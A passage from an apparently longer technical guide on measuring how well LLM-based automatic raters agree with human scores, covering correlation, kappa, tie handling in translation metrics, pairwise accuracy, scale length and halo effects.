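*r* = *s* / √(*s*² + 1)

The rater is equally accurate in every row below, but its correlation doubles from the first to the last:

| Spread of human scores (*s*) | Correlation | MAE, if errors are normally distributed |
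|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.8 |

The ICC and alpha also depend on the spread of the scores. If the human scores in the first example were 2, 5 and 8, and the rater again added two points to each, the ICC would be 0.82 instead of 0.33.

Scores often fall in a narrow range when the responses come from strong models. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an automatic rater's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the mean scores of 16 experts. But on one dimension, both the rater and the experts gave scores close to the maximum, which left little variation for a rank correlation to measure. A low correlation in such a case doesn't prove the rater is bad. The share of scores within one point of the human score is more informative, though a rater that gives everything top marks would also do well on it.

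Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, provide an unusually clear example of both narrow and wide spreads. Their benchmark has models translate English sentences into another language and back, and three automatic raters score how much of the meaning survived, from 1 to 5. To validate the raters, they chose 300 translations with equal numbers in each of four score bands. Across all 300, the raters agreed well with one another, with an alpha of 0.82. Within the individual bands, alpha fell to between −0.26 and 0.49, although the raters were still within one point of each other at least 85% of the time:

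| Average score from the automatic raters | Alpha between them | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.11 | 96% |
| 2 to 3 | −0.11 | 88% |
| 3 to 4 | −0.26 | 85% |
| 4 to 5 | 0.49 | 99% |
| All | 0.82 | 92% |

The negative values come from how the bands were defined. If three scores must average between 3 and 4, a high score from one rater has to go with a lower score from another.

Spreading the items evenly across the scale, by contrast, tends to raise the correlation. The average of the three raters correlated with the average of three linguists at 0.78, but most translations in normal use score near the top, so an ordinary sample would have a narrower spread and probably a lower correlation. Burkert and colleagues call their balanced sample a more stringent test than normal use. That is fair in that it includes many poor and middling translations, which are harder to score, but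 the wide spread also raises the correlation. They also report an MAE of 0.69 and a signed bias of −0.21, which make the result easier to interpret.

A team that balances its calibration set in this way can calculate a weighted correlation, weighting each item by how common its band is in normal use. Either way, it should report the standard deviation of the human scores.

### Putting an interval on a correlation

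Correlations from small calibration sets are imprecise. With 50 independent items and an observed correlation of 0.60, the standard approximation for normally distributed scores gives a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.75. With 100 items, the interval is 0.46 to 0.71.

That approximation treats every item as independent, which is wrong when several responses share a prompt. A hard or ambiguous prompt affects all its responses at once, so 300 responses to 100 prompts may carry much less information than 300 responses to 300 prompts. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can allow for this if it resamples whole prompts:

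1. From a set of, say, 100 prompts, draw 100 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the responses to each drawn prompt, with their human and automatic scores. If a prompt appears twice, include its responses twice.
3. Calculate the correlation on this new set.
4. Repeat the process a few thousand times, and take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the results as the ends of a 95% interval.

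Narayanan did this with SummEval, resampling the source articles 2,000 times and keeping all 16 summaries of each article together. For coherence, the model's correlation with the experts was 0.54 higher than its correlation with the crowdworkers, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.60. Narayanan calculated this difference inside each resample, which is also the right way to compare two automatic raters, because each resample then gives both raters the same mix of easy and hard prompts.

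The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of prompts. With the three prompts in the reversed example, one resample in nine would contain the same prompt three times and give a correlation of −1. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, because most types of bootstrap interval were too narrow in its simulations. Those simulations covered averages and differences between averages, so they don't show how badly correlations are affected. Even so, a bootstrap interval from 40 prompts is best treated as a minimum for the uncertainty.

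### What recent studies report

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) tested 54 models as automatic raters. Three trained annotators compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and marked each answer wrong, partly right or right. Each model did the same task twice, with the order of the answer and the reference swapped the second time, and Han and colleagues averaged the two scores.

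The first step kept the 36 models whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average. The second step compared each model with the three annotators individually, using Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure that the next section explains. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801. Han and colleagues counted 23 models as human-like because each model's kappa was within one standard deviation of that average. Four models were above that range and nine were below it.

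Han and colleagues justify the second step with a hypothetical rater that scores 0.3 too low on a scale from 0 to 1, and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. The reasoning is sound, but none of the strong models in their results shows this pattern. All 27 models that passed both steps had correlations of at least 0.826, and no other model got above 0.823, so a slightly stricter correlation threshold alone would have selected the same models. One likely reason is that a three-level scale with a reference answer gives raters little room to be lenient. Some weaker models did have similar correlations but different kappas. Two with correlations of 0.67 had kappas of 0.53 and 0.62.

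There is also little evidence for calling the top four models "super-consistent". The highest kappa was 0.813, only 0.012 above the human average, and the standard deviation came from three pairs of annotators. Han and colleagues leave open whether these models are more reliable than people or are missing nuances that people disagree about.

Tiwari found much larger errors of both kinds in LLaMA-3-8B, the consistent but lenient rater described earlier, and in a second small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Both scored responses from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, from 0 to 100:

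| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with people | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Spearman correlation with people | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| MAE | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Signed bias | +23.0 | +9.5 |

The more consistent model agreed less with people. Comparing the last two rows shows that about nine-tenths of LLaMA's total error came from scoring too high, compared with about three-quarters of Qwen's. Subtracting 23 points from every LLaMA score would remove its average bias, but its correlation would still be 0.28. A constant error is easy to fix once a team has measured it, but fixing the order of the scores takes a better rater or a better prompt.

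The two models' scores correlated with each other at 0.53, more closely than either model's did with human scores, so agreement between automatic raters is weak evidence that they are right. Agreement with human scores also varied widely by subject. Qwen's correlation was 0.68 on factual questions, 0.51 on mathematics and 0.13 on both reasoning and writing, though these figures are rough because each subject had only 60 responses. Tiwari's intervals for the overall correlations, 0.15 to 0.41 for LLaMA and 0.18 to 0.49 for Qwen, may also be too narrow, because the bootstrap resampled responses individually even though there were three for each question.

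Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, give a broader picture. They reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026 and collected the most common measures of agreement with human experts:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Share of identical judgements | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |

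The lower correlations came mostly from open-ended counselling and from clinical texts scored on several dimensions. GPT-4o reached only 0.48 on counselling responses. But the studies used different tasks, scales and spreads of quality, so these figures can't be used to rank the raters. Within a single study, the choice of reference label can also change the result a lot. One automatic rater matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first test is very lenient because the rater only has to agree with one expert, whichever one that is.

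### Choosing a statistic for the purpose

If the scores will be used to rank systems, a team should average the human and automatic scores separately for each system, then compare the two rankings. Being equally lenient to every system doesn't change an automatic rater's ranking, but favouring one system can. Kendall's tau is coarse when there are few systems, because five systems make only ten pairs and reversing one pair lowers tau by 0.2.

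High agreement also doesn't make a small difference between two systems trustworthy. In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, significance tests on uncorrected scores often found differences that didn't exist. On 5-point scales, the risk was greatest when the ICC was between 0.80 and 0.90, which many researchers would consider excellent. This is likely because less random error makes it easier for a test to detect any difference, including one caused by the rater's bias. Such comparisons need the corrections covered later.

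When a rater is used to choose the best of several responses to a prompt, only its comparisons between those responses matter. The most direct check is how often its top choice matches people's top choice, compared with how often a random choice would. The team should also count how often two or more responses tie for the highest score, because the rater's scores then give no basis for choosing between them.

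Whether a response passes depends on where a rater places it on the scale. If the pass mark in the first example were 3, people would pass only response C, while the lenient rater would pass all three. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports Cohen's kappa on the pass-or-fail decision alongside correlations and MAE, because a high correlation doesn't guarantee agreement at the pass mark. A team should also count wrongful passes and wrongful fails separately, because one is usually more harmful than the other.

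| Purpose | What to compare | Main statistic | Report alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Average score of each system | Kendall's tau or Spearman | Signed bias for each system |
| Choosing the best response | Responses to the same prompt | How often the top choices match | Correlation of differences within prompts; share of tied top scores |
| Applying a pass mark | Pass or fail on each response | Cohen's kappa at the pass mark | Wrongful passes and fails; signed bias and MAE near the mark |

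## Measuring agreement on win, loss and tie verdicts

Verdicts are labels, so a team measures agreement on them by counting matches. The result depends heavily on how the team treats ties, and agreement on the same 200 pairs can be 68.5% or 85.6%.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose people and an automatic rater each compare 200 pairs of responses. Each pair has one response from a new model and one from an old model, and a win means the new model's response was better.

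| | Rater: win | Rater: loss | Rater: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: win | 76 | 10 | 4 | 90 |
| People: loss | 12 | 55 | 3 | 70 |
| People: tie | 20 | 14 | 6 | 40 |
| Total | 108 | 79 | 13 | 200 |

Percentage agreement is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts match. Here it is (76 + 55 + 6) / 200, or 68.5%.

Some of those matches are luck. People said "win" on 45% of pairs and the rater on 54%, so even if their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "win" on about 0.45 × 0.54 = 24.3% of pairs. The same calculation gives 13.8% for losses and 1.3% for ties, which makes 39.4% in all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance,

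κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.685 − 0.394) / (1 − 0.394) = 0.48

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A rater that always chose "win" would agree with people on 45% of these pairs but have a kappa of 0.

Many studies leave ties out, and there is more than one way to do it:

| Treatment of ties | Pairs left | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every pair | 200 | 68.5% | 0.48 |
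| Drop pairs that people called a tie | 160 | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| Drop pairs that either side called a tie | 153 | 85.6% | 0.71 |

The rater is the same in every row. Its main weakness is that it found only 6 of the 40 ties and picked a winner in the other 34 (automatic raters often declare too few ties, as a later section explains). Dropping the ties hides this weakness. The weakness matters even to a team that only wants to know which model is better, because those 34 verdicts didn't split evenly between the two models. People gave the new model 20 more wins than losses, while the rater gave it 29 more. Of that difference of 9, 6 came from pairs that people had called ties.

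Another problem with the last row is that the rater can remove a hard pair from the calculation by calling it a tie. For example, Zheng and colleagues' figure of 85% without ties leaves out the pairs on which GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts when the order of the answers changed, because those counted as ties.

Researchers who report agreement should therefore state how they treated ties. They should also give the automatic rater's recall for ties, which is the share of people's ties that the rater also called ties (6 of 40, or 15%), and its precision, which is the share of the rater's ties that people also called ties (6 of 13, or 46%). Preferably, they should print the full table of nine counts so that readers can calculate other measures of agreement.

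### Agreement and kappa for 21 raters

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) made the largest recent comparison of the two statistics in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 models from nine providers as raters and collected about 541,000 judgements on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has human preference votes, including ties. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one response is marked as better.

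On MT-Bench, every rater's kappa was 33 to 41 points below its raw agreement. The best rater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well raters can tell good responses from bad, because it doesn't correct for chance.

But correcting for chance can't explain most of that gap. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, so an agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. Ties are the more likely explanation. Norman and colleagues leave pairs that people called ties out of raw agreement but appear to include them in kappa. Doing the same with the 200 pairs above produces a gap of the same size, where agreement is 81.9% without people's ties and kappa is 0.48 with them. On RewardBench, which has no human ties, the average gap was only about 10 points, and chance correction alone would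 produce a gap of about 9.

The kappas are still useful. They ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, where agreement between people is also low. In Zheng and colleagues' study, two people gave the same verdict 63% of the time with ties counted, which is a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement is one third.

Norman and colleagues also found that a rater's rank on one benchmark was a poor guide to its rank on another. Their abstract puts the largest shift at 14 places, though their full results show Llama 3.3 70B falling 15 places, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Some of this movement is probably noise. The 21 kappas on MT-Bench are so close together that neighbouring raters differ by less than 0.01 on average, and the study gives no confidence intervals. But the benchmarks also test different abilities, as three OpenAI models show:

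| Rater | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The newer models were much better at recognising a correct answer but no better at predicting which response people would prefer. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a rater on at least one benchmark of correctness and one of human preference. They switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning to keep the comparison fair, so a team that leaves reasoning on may get different results, especially on mathematics and code.

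Qwen 3 8B was also consistent but biased, with the highest consistency of the raters they ran repeatedly and the strongest position bias of all 21.

### Why kappa depends on how common each label is

Kappa has a weakness of its own. Suppose a rater picks the response people prefer 90% of the time, whichever response that is, and there are no ties. Its kappa still depends on how often people prefer response A:

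| People prefer A | Rater | Agreement | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | Right 90% of the time | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 90% of pairs | Right 90% of the time | 90% | 0.59 | 0.87 | 90% |
| 95% of pairs | Right 90% of the time | 90% | 0.43 | 0.88 | 90% |
| 100% of pairs | Right 90% of the time | 90% | 0.00 | 0.89 | Undefined |
| 95% of pairs | Always says A | 95% | 0.00 | 0.95 | 50% |

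When one label is very common, two raters will often agree by chance, so kappa can be low even when they agree on most pairs. This is partly reasonable, because a set of pairs in which A nearly always wins is weak evidence that a rater can recognise a win for B. But it also means you can't compare kappas from two datasets with different mixes of labels.

Norman and colleagues describe an extreme case. The standard way of loading RewardBench puts the better response first in every pair, so the correct label is always A and every rater gets a kappa of exactly 0. Shuffling the order raised the kappas to between 0.62 and 0.90. The choice of which response to call A is arbitrary, so shuffling each pair is an easy way to make the two labels about equally common. Shuffling doesn't change the number of ties, though, so rare ties can still affect kappa.

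The alternatives in the table handle uneven labels differently. Gwet's AC1 uses another estimate of chance agreement, which falls when one label dominates. AC1 therefore stays high for a good rater, but it is also 0.95 for a rater that picks A every time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the rater's recall for each label. It doesn't change with the mix of labels, and it gives a low score to a rater that always picks A. For the 200 pairs at the start of this section it is only 59%, because recall for ties is low. However, a rare label counts as much as a common one, so a handful of ties can change the result a lot. Balanced accuracy also treats the human labels as correct, while kappa treats both sets of labels the same way.

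Two other statistics are useful for different purposes, though neither solves the problem of uneven labels. Krippendorff's alpha works for verdicts as well as scores. With two raters it is usually close to kappa, and for the 200 pairs it is also 0.48. Weighted kappa suits a team that cares much more about reversed verdicts than about missed ties. If confusing a win with a tie counts as half an error, weighted kappa is 0.56 for the same pairs.

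Reporting kappa and percentage agreement on the same pairs, along with the recall for each label, would give most readers what they need, since no single number is enough.

### Ties between scores

Ties also cause problems when verdicts come from comparing scores, as machine translation researchers have studied closely. Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests automatic measures of translation quality against human scores. For most of its history, it used some version of Kendall's tau to measure how well the two agreed on individual translations.

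*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) showed that this had stopped working well. The human scores now came from experts who marked errors, so two translations without errors received the same score. In the 2022 English-to-German data, the human scores were tied for 53% of pairs of translations of the same sentence. The newer automatic measures, which prompted a language model for a score, also produced many ties, while older trained measures produced almost none.

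Their example has six translations and two automatic raters, called X and Y here:

| Translation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rater X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Rater Y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Six translations make 15 pairs. Rater X is right about 14 of them, including all six ties, and only reverses the last two translations. Rater Y is right about nine and invents a difference in each of the six ties. X is clearly better, but Kendall's tau doesn't reflect this. Let *C* be the number of pairs that the rater and people put in the same order, *D* the number they put in opposite orders, *T*ₕ the number that only people tied, *T*ᵣ the number that only the rater tied, and *T*ₕᵣ the number that both tied:

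| Statistic | Formula | Rater X | Rater Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | (*C* − *D*) / all pairs | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b | (*C* − *D*) / √((*C* + *D* + *T*ₕ)(*C* + *D* + *T*ᵣ)) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| WMT's 2013 version | (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise accuracy with ties | (*C* + *T*ₕᵣ) / all pairs | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The versions of tau differ in what they divide by, but none of them adds credit for a correct tie. WMT's version gives Rater Y a perfect score because it ignores every pair that people tied. Two other versions that WMT has used also ignore those pairs, and they penalise a rater for declaring a tie when people didn't.

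Among 18 measures tested on English to German translation, a GPT-4 rater ranked first under tau-b but 15th under one of WMT's versions of tau, which penalizes a false tie as heavily as a reversed pair. Under that version, a rater can improve its result by breaking its ties at random. When Deutsch and colleagues did this to MaTESe, which often gives tied scores, its result rose from −0.46 to about 0.15.

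Tau-b has a different flaw. It is undefined when a rater gives every translation of a sentence the same score, and WMT left such sentences out of the average. A rater could therefore benefit from giving tied scores on difficult sentences. MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences, while the average for Metric-X, a trained measure, covered 1,133. MaTESe ranked higher overall, but Metric-X did better on the 773 sentences they shared.

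Deutsch and colleagues recommend pairwise accuracy with ties, the last row of the table. It is always defined and easy to explain, since it is simply percentage agreement on win, loss and tie verdicts, calculated from scores. That also means it shares percentage agreement's weakness. If people tie most pairs, a rater that calls everything a tie will look respectable. The results of three WMT datasets, as reported by Deutsch and colleagues, by Maheswaran, Carini and colleagues (2025), in *TASER*, and by Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, show how much the starting point varies:

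| Dataset | Same score for every translation of a sentence | Best automatic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, English to German | 0.534 | 0.605 |
| 2024, three language pairs | 0.515 | 0.596 |
| 2025, 14 language pairs | 0.193 | 0.558 |

In 2022, the best measure's accuracy was only seven points higher than that of a useless one. In 2025, the best accuracy was lower, but its lead over a useless measure was far larger because most of the human scores that year used a scale of 0 to 100, where exact ties are rarer. An accuracy of 0.6 therefore means little unless the report also gives the share of pairs that people scored as ties.

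### Tie calibration

Pairwise accuracy with ties is unfair to raters that score on a fine scale. A rater that gives two equally good translations 0.812 and 0.815 has nearly found a tie, but it gets no credit. Deutsch and colleagues' solution is tie calibration, which chooses a threshold below which two scores count as equal:

1. Calculate the difference between the rater's scores for each pair of responses to the same prompt.
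2. Take each difference that occurs in the data as a possible threshold.
3. For each threshold, call every pair with a difference no larger than it a tie, and calculate the accuracy.
4. Keep the threshold with the highest accuracy.

For Rater Y in the example, a threshold of 1 turns five pairs into ties. Three of them are real ties and two are not, so the number of correct pairs rises from nine to ten and the accuracy from 0.60 to 0.67. A threshold of 2 gives the same accuracy, and any higher threshold gives a lower one. The threshold therefore improves Y's accuracy somewhat, but it stays far below X's.

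For English to German, the tie threshold was 4 points for the GPT-4 rater and 15 for a GPT-3.5 rater, on a scale of 0 to 100. A 10-point difference between the GPT-3.5 rater's scores was therefore best treated as a tie.

Without calibration, a comparison between scores and win, loss or tie verdicts partly measures how fine the scale is, because a rater that scores from 1 to 5 will produce many ties and one that scores from 0 to 100 will produce few. Calibration can add ties, but it can't separate two responses that received the same score.

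A tie threshold may not carry over to new data. Deutsch and colleagues set one for BLEURT-20, a trained measure, on 2021 data and applied it to 2022 data. For English to German, accuracy changed by only about 2%. For Chinese to English, the threshold transferred badly, probably because people had tied 23% of pairs in one year and 41% in the other. Deutsch and colleagues choose the threshold on the test data, which they consider fair because every measure gets the same advantage. That is reasonable for ranking raters, but it makes each rater look slightly better than it would on new items. A team that plans to use the threshold should choose it on one part of the calibration set and measure accuracy on the rest.

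The resulting verdicts can also be inconsistent with each other. With a threshold of 1, scores of 1 and 2 tie, and scores of 2 and 3 tie, but 3 beats 1.

Tie-calibrated accuracy quickly became standard in translation research. WMT adopted it as an official measure in 2023, according to *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* (2023), and Lavie and colleagues still used it in 2025 to compare scores for individual translations. Its critics include Dilanni and Deutsch, one of whom helped invent it. They object that, like Kendall's tau, it ignores the size of a difference, and they prefer the correlation of score differences described in the previous section. They took second and third rounds of human scores for the same translations and ranked them alongside the automatic metrics. If people are the best judges, the human scores should come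 first. The two rounds came 5th and 8th under tie-calibrated accuracy, but 1st and 2nd under the correlation of differences.

That is a good reason to prefer the correlation when people have given scores, but not when they have given only verdicts, because verdicts don't show how large a difference is. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) goes further and cites later work that found tie calibration unreliable. It avoids the problem by comparing whole systems, whose average scores are rarely equal.

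### Comparing whole systems

For whole systems, the simplest statistic is again a form of pairwise accuracy. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) defines it as the share of system pairs that the automatic measure ranks in the same order as people do. This is Kendall's tau rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Pairwise accuracy treats every human preference as certain. When people's scores barely separate two systems, the automatic rater still gains or loses a full point, even though the order of the two systems is close to chance. To address this, *To Ship or Not to Ship* also reports accuracy on only the pairs with a statistically significant difference in human scores. In *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) instead propose soft pairwise accuracy, which keeps every pair and compares the statistical confidence in the human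 preference with that in the automatic rater's.

The confidence comes from a permutation test, which the team runs once with human scores and once with the rater's scores:

1. Calculate how far system *i*'s average score is above system *j*'s.
2. For each prompt, swap the two systems' scores or leave them as they are, at random, and recalculate the difference between the averages.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these differences that are at least as large as the real one.

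A p-value near 0 means that *i* is almost certainly better, a value near 1 means that *j* is, and 0.5 means that the scores can't separate them. If *p*ʰ is the p-value from the human scores and *p*ʳ the one from the rater's,

soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of systems of (1 − |*p*ʰ − *p*ʳ|)

Here is an example with three systems and two raters:

| Pair | People's p-value | Rater 1's p-value | Rater 2's p-value |
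|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A and C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B and C | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Pairwise accuracy | | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Soft pairwise accuracy | | 0.92 | 0.79 |

People prefer B to C only very slightly. Both raters favour C, so plain accuracy counts the pair as wrong for both. But Rater 1 favours C only slightly, while Rater 2 favours it with full confidence, and only the soft version of accuracy penalises Rater 2 more.

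The soft version also separates raters more finely. Plain accuracy can take only a limited number of values, and on one dataset with 14 systems, Thompson and colleagues found that 21 automatic measures produced only 11 distinct values. WMT has used soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems since 2024, and recent work such as Shayegh and Kazemi's *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) still uses it as the main statistic. In practice, the two versions rank raters almost identically. When Lavie and colleagues calculated both for the 2025 results, most raters' two scores differed by less than 0.01, but the soft version divided the raters into 20 statistically distinct groups instead of 10.

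In the 2025 results, GPT-4.1 was in the top group for judging systems, with a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.85. For judging individual translations, it was in the 18th group, with a tie-calibrated accuracy of 0.49. That put it behind chrF, a much older measure that only counts short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference. Lavie and colleagues can't fully explain this, but they point to harder and longer source texts that year. If the language models used only a few values on a scale where people used many, tied scores may also have contributed, because tie calibration can't break ties.

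The choice of systems also affects these results. Shayegh and colleagues split the human scores in five WMT datasets into one score for errors of meaning and one for errors of fluency. The systems differed much more in meaning than in fluency, so the overall human ranking mostly reflected meaning. Its soft pairwise accuracy was 0.94 against the ranking by meaning and 0.76 against the ranking by fluency. An automatic rater that was excellent at judging fluency would have looked mediocre on this data. A team whose candidate models are all accurate but differ in tone should test its rater on models like those, because high agreement on models that differ mainly in accuracy is weak evidence that the rater can judge tone.

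## Scoring on graded scales and several dimensions

The main argument for detailed scoring is that it shows what is wrong with a response. If a chatbot averages 4.5 for accuracy and 2.5 for tone, its developer knows to work on tone. Shayegh and colleagues could rank translation systems separately for meaning and for fluency only because the human annotators had recorded the two kinds of error separately. They could not have recovered those rankings from overall verdicts about which translation was better.

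A team can also set a pass mark on a score, and the rater needs only one response at a time. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research institute RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) point out that some tasks offer no second response to compare. In one of their test cases, an AI agent tries to order DNA from a supplier. This leaves a single log, from which the rater has to judge how far the agent got.

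### Averages and profiles

Averaging scores on several dimensions also gives a more reliable result than using a single score. Suppose a rater scores five dimensions, and the scores correlate with one another at 0.4. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of the five has a reliability of (5 × 0.4) / (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 0.77, compared with 0.4 for a single score.

Errors that cancel when a rater's five scores are averaged still matter when the scores are read separately. If the rater matches a person on each dimension 80% of the time, and the matches are independent, it matches on all five only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. The average can therefore be useful even when the five scores, taken together, are unreliable. This is a problem because the separate scores were the reason for using five dimensions.

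Both calculations assume that errors on different dimensions are unrelated. If the rater's mistakes all fall on the same responses, it matches the whole profile 80% of the time, but the average score is much worse than its reliability suggests. Suppose only half of the 0.4 correlation comes from the quality of the response and the other half from its length, which raises all five scores together. Quality then accounts for 0.2 of the variance of each score, length for 0.2 and independent error for 0.6. Averaging five scores cuts the independent error to 0.12 but does not change the other two parts, so quality makes up 0.2 / 0.52, or 38%, of the variance of the average. The formula still gives 77% because it includes the variance due to length with the variance due to quality.

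*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives the same warning about Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability across several questions. Clustered errors can raise it, so a high alpha doesn't show that a rater is accurate.

### How long the scale should be

A longer scale often adds only a little information. If a rater's only error is rounding to whole points on a 5-point scale, and quality is normally distributed around the middle of the scale with a standard deviation of 1 point, the rounded scores correlate with the exact ones at about 0.95. A yes-or-no verdict with the cut-off in the middle still correlates at 0.80. Rounding loses more information when the responses are close in quality. With a standard deviation of half a point, the correlation for whole-point scores falls to about 0.86.

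The choice of numbers could still matter if people and models use a range differently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each. They then compared the average human score for each item with the average model score, using the ICC for absolute agreement:

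| Scale | ICC between people and models | Average error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

This experiment varied the numeric range of the scale. It doesn't test the number of categories, because raters could give fractions on every scale. Anyone who would have given 7 out of 10 could give 3.5 out of 5. It isn't obvious why the range should matter.

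The lead of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 is too small to act on. The 0 to 10 scale did worse by a larger margin, but some of that came from the human raters. Li and colleagues also report six men and six women separately. The reliability of the men's panel was 0.904 on the shortest scale and 0.836 on 0 to 10, while the women's stayed at 0.93. On 0 to 10, the models' agreement with the women was 0.805, but with the men it was only 0.751. The six men, all students, may have used that scale erratically.

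The ranking of the scales also changed with the task. Agreement was highest on 0 to 10 for MT-Bench (an ICC of 0.570, compared with 0.517 on 0 to 5) and on 0 to 100 for STS-B, where raters judge how similar two sentences are. With 25 items per benchmark, either exception could be due to chance. Agreement varied much more with the task than with the scale. On 0 to 5, the ICC was 0.905 for STS-B and 0.517 for MT-Bench.

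When the scale changes, models don't just convert their scores to the new range. Li and colleagues rescaled each model's scores and compared them across the three scales. The average ICC was 0.95 for judging toxic language but 0.74 for MT-Bench, where a small model, Mistral-7B, scored only 0.48. So two studies of open-ended responses that used different scales may not be comparable, even if they used the same rater.

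A scale of 0 to 5 is a reasonable default, partly because a rubric can describe what each of the six grades means, which it can't do for the 101 grades on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Scores that bunch together

A graded scale distinguishes systems poorly when the rater uses only a small part of it. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) compares AI systems that design teaching material. The automatic rater scored every system near the maximum on several criteria, including inclusivity, and the largest gap it found between systems was under 7% of the scale. Expert teachers described clear differences in creativity and usefulness in their written comments, but their numerical ratings were also inconclusive, so the problem lies partly in the rubric.

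Scores can also bunch in the middle. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian school essays on the five competencies of the national exam, ENEM, for a total out of 1,000. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it.

Part of that pattern is an artifact of error in the human scores. The top fifth includes essays that people happened to overrate, and any second rater would tend to score those lower. Sunkavalli therefore repeated the test on four sets of English essays that two trained people had scored, using one person's scores to sort the essays and the other's to measure the gap. The bunching remained in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last. A team can't assume that its automatic rater does or doesn't bunch scores, but comparing histograms of the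 rater's scores and the human scores will usually show whether it does.

The models also differed widely in strictness. The most lenient and the strictest were 219 points apart on ENEM, or about 44 points per competency, which is slightly more than one grade (40 points). Yet all the models' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the models' average scores spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained people differed by about 1%. A pass mark that works for one model can therefore fail most essays when another model with a similar correlation scores them.

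### One impression behind every score

When people rate several qualities of the same thing, a good overall impression tends to raise all the scores. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It is hard to measure because good writers often deserve high scores on every quality. In Sunkavalli's data, the five competency scores correlated with one another at 0.48 to 0.79 for the models, but also at 0.64 for people.

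Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model to separate halo from real quality, accounting for each essay's overall quality, each rater's strictness and each competency's difficulty. Any correlation left between a rater's competency scores is a sign of halo. This remaining correlation averaged 0.26 across the 12 models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

Halo first looked worse in the models than in trained people, but the human figures came from different essays and a different rubric. When the models and trained people scored the same traits of the same English essays, the models showed less halo. The models' median was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other. The two people had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Sunkavalli considers the question open because these values change a lot depending on which raters are included in the statistical model. Still, there is no good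 evidence that halo is worse in models than in people.

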